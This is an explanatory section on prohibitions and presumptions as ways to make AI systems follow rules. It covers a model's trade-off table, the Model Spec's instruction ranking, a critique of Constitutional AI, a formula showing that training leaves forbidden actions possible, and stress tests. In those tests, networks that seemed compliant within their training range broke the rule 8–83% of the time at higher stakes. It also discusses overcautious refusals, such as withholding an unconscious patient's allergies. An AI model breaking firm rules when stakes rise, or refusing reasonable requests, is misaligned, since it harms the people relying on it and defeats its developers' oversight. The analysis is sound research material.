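### Rules that no reward can outweigh

Developers may not want an AI to learn every rule from experience. They could prohibit some actions completely, which guarantees that the AI will never take them but prevents it from discovering that a prohibition was a mistake. Brennan and colleagues compare prohibitions with presumptions of different strengths. In their model, a presumption works like imaginary past experience in which people rewarded following the rule, so a stronger one takes more real experience to overcome.

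The table covers 139 encounters with one situation. The middle column gives the average number of violations in a series of single checks if people never want the AI to break the rule. The last column gives the chance that a group of 100 copies survives if people want the AI to break the rule 5% of the time.

| Presumption against breaking the rule | Average violations if the rule is right | Chance of survival if the rule is sometimes wrong |
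|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 | 92% |
| 100 imaginary cases | 0.87 | 31% |
| 10,000 imaginary cases | 0.014 | 0.1% |
| Complete prohibition | 0 | 0.1% |

The presumptions that give the most protection when the rule is right perform worst when it is sometimes wrong. The chances of survival are low because every copy that makes the wrong choice is assumed to disappear. In practice, a company whose AI occasionally refused a reasonable request would probably lose some customers but keep the AI. Brennan and colleagues find that if copies can survive a mistaken refusal, always following a rule can be best even when the rule is occasionally wrong.

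A prohibition therefore makes most sense when developers are confident in the rule and breaking it would be disastrous. It also works better for specific situations than for broad ones. A hospital could forbid its AI from publishing patients' records with little risk of regret, but forbidding it from sharing any record with anyone would harm patients who have to move to another hospital.

OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, ranks instructions so that a model can tell which to follow when they conflict. If a rule of conduct outranks a user's request, the model should follow the rule however valuable the request is. This is a form of strict priority (see section 5), which no single number can fully represent when the aims vary continuously.

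Written principles are not always ranked. In Constitutional AI, a training method developed by Anthropic, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to principles written in ordinary language. Spizzirri objects that telling a model to be both helpful and harmless describes the conflict between the two without resolving it. The model has to learn how to balance them in training, and the balance is then stored in its parameters, where even its designers cannot easily inspect it.

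A ranking would address part of this objection, but people would still have to interpret it. Suppose the hospital ranks protecting medical records above helping doctors, and a doctor elsewhere urgently needs to know an unconscious patient's allergies. If the ranking has no exceptions, the AI must refuse to share them. If the hospital allows an exception for emergencies, someone has to weigh privacy against health again to decide how serious an emergency must be.

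A rule can also be absolute on paper but not in the model's behaviour. Brennan and colleagues count something as a prohibition only if the AI's chance of taking the forbidden action is zero. Training on human feedback usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the model's earlier behaviour. With two possible actions, the ideal result of this training is:

new odds of the forbidden action = old odds × e^(γ × reward gap)

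Here the reward gap is the forbidden action's reward minus the permitted one's, and γ sets how strongly training follows the reward. If people prefer the permitted action, the gap is negative and lowers the odds of the forbidden one, but no finite gap brings those odds to zero. If the old odds were even and the exponent were −10, the model would still choose the forbidden action about 45 times in a million, so a company with a million such requests a day would see dozens of violations daily. A separate blocking program, like the one in section 4, could reduce that number.

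Evaluators can test how firm a rule is by keeping the rule the same and raising the value of breaking it. Brennan and colleagues tried this on their small networks in situations where people had never rewarded the task, raising its stakes to 6, twice the highest value in training. Two networks that had learned to predict what people would reward broke the rule 8% and 9% of the time. A third, which had also received an explicit signal marking the situations where the rule always applied, broke it 43% of the time.

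Two other networks, which learned by repeating whatever earned them a reward, never broke the rule within the range of stakes they had trained on. At stakes of 6, they broke it 69% and 83% of the time. A developer who tested them only within the training range would have wrongly concluded that they followed the rule whatever the stakes.
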